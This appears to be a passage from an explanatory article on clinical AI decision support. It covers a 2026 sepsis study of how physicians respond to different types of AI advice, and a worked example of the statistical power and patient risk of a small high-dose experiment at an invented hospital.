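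Another option is to leave the decision to a clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that doctors can correct poor advice. Across 6,928 past patients, an AI system's recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions, each with one of three types of advice. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice. With less prescriptive advice, the figure was 42.9 per cent.

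Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that even weak recommendations prompted the physicians to reconsider their assessments. If so, a system that gives no recommendations for excluded patients may lose this benefit. However, complex cases aren't always poorly supported by data, and comparing types of advice doesn't show how well physicians would do without advice. Doctors also can't easily tell a new and better recommendation from a mistake. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, points out that a system meant to improve on current care must sometimes recommend something unusual, possibly without explaining why.

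A hospital can also collect the missing data with a small experiment. Suppose the invented hospital randomly assigns 25 patients over 80 to the high dose and 25 to the low dose, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15. The difference between the group means has a standard error of 15√(2/25) = 4.2 points. If the high dose lowers the mean score from 50 to 30, the difference is almost five standard errors, and the experiment would almost certainly detect the harm. If the high dose raises the mean to 55, the difference is only 1.2 standard errors, and the hospital would need about 140 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

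Such an experiment exposes patients to the risk the support limit was meant to avoid. In the harmful case, the 25 patients on the high dose would score 20 points lower on average than they would have on the low dose. The hospital could reduce this risk by starting with patients just over 80, whose responses are more likely to resemble those already on record, and stopping early if those patients do badly. If doctors had avoided the high dose because they knew it damages older patients' kidneys, they would have good reason not to run the experiment at all.
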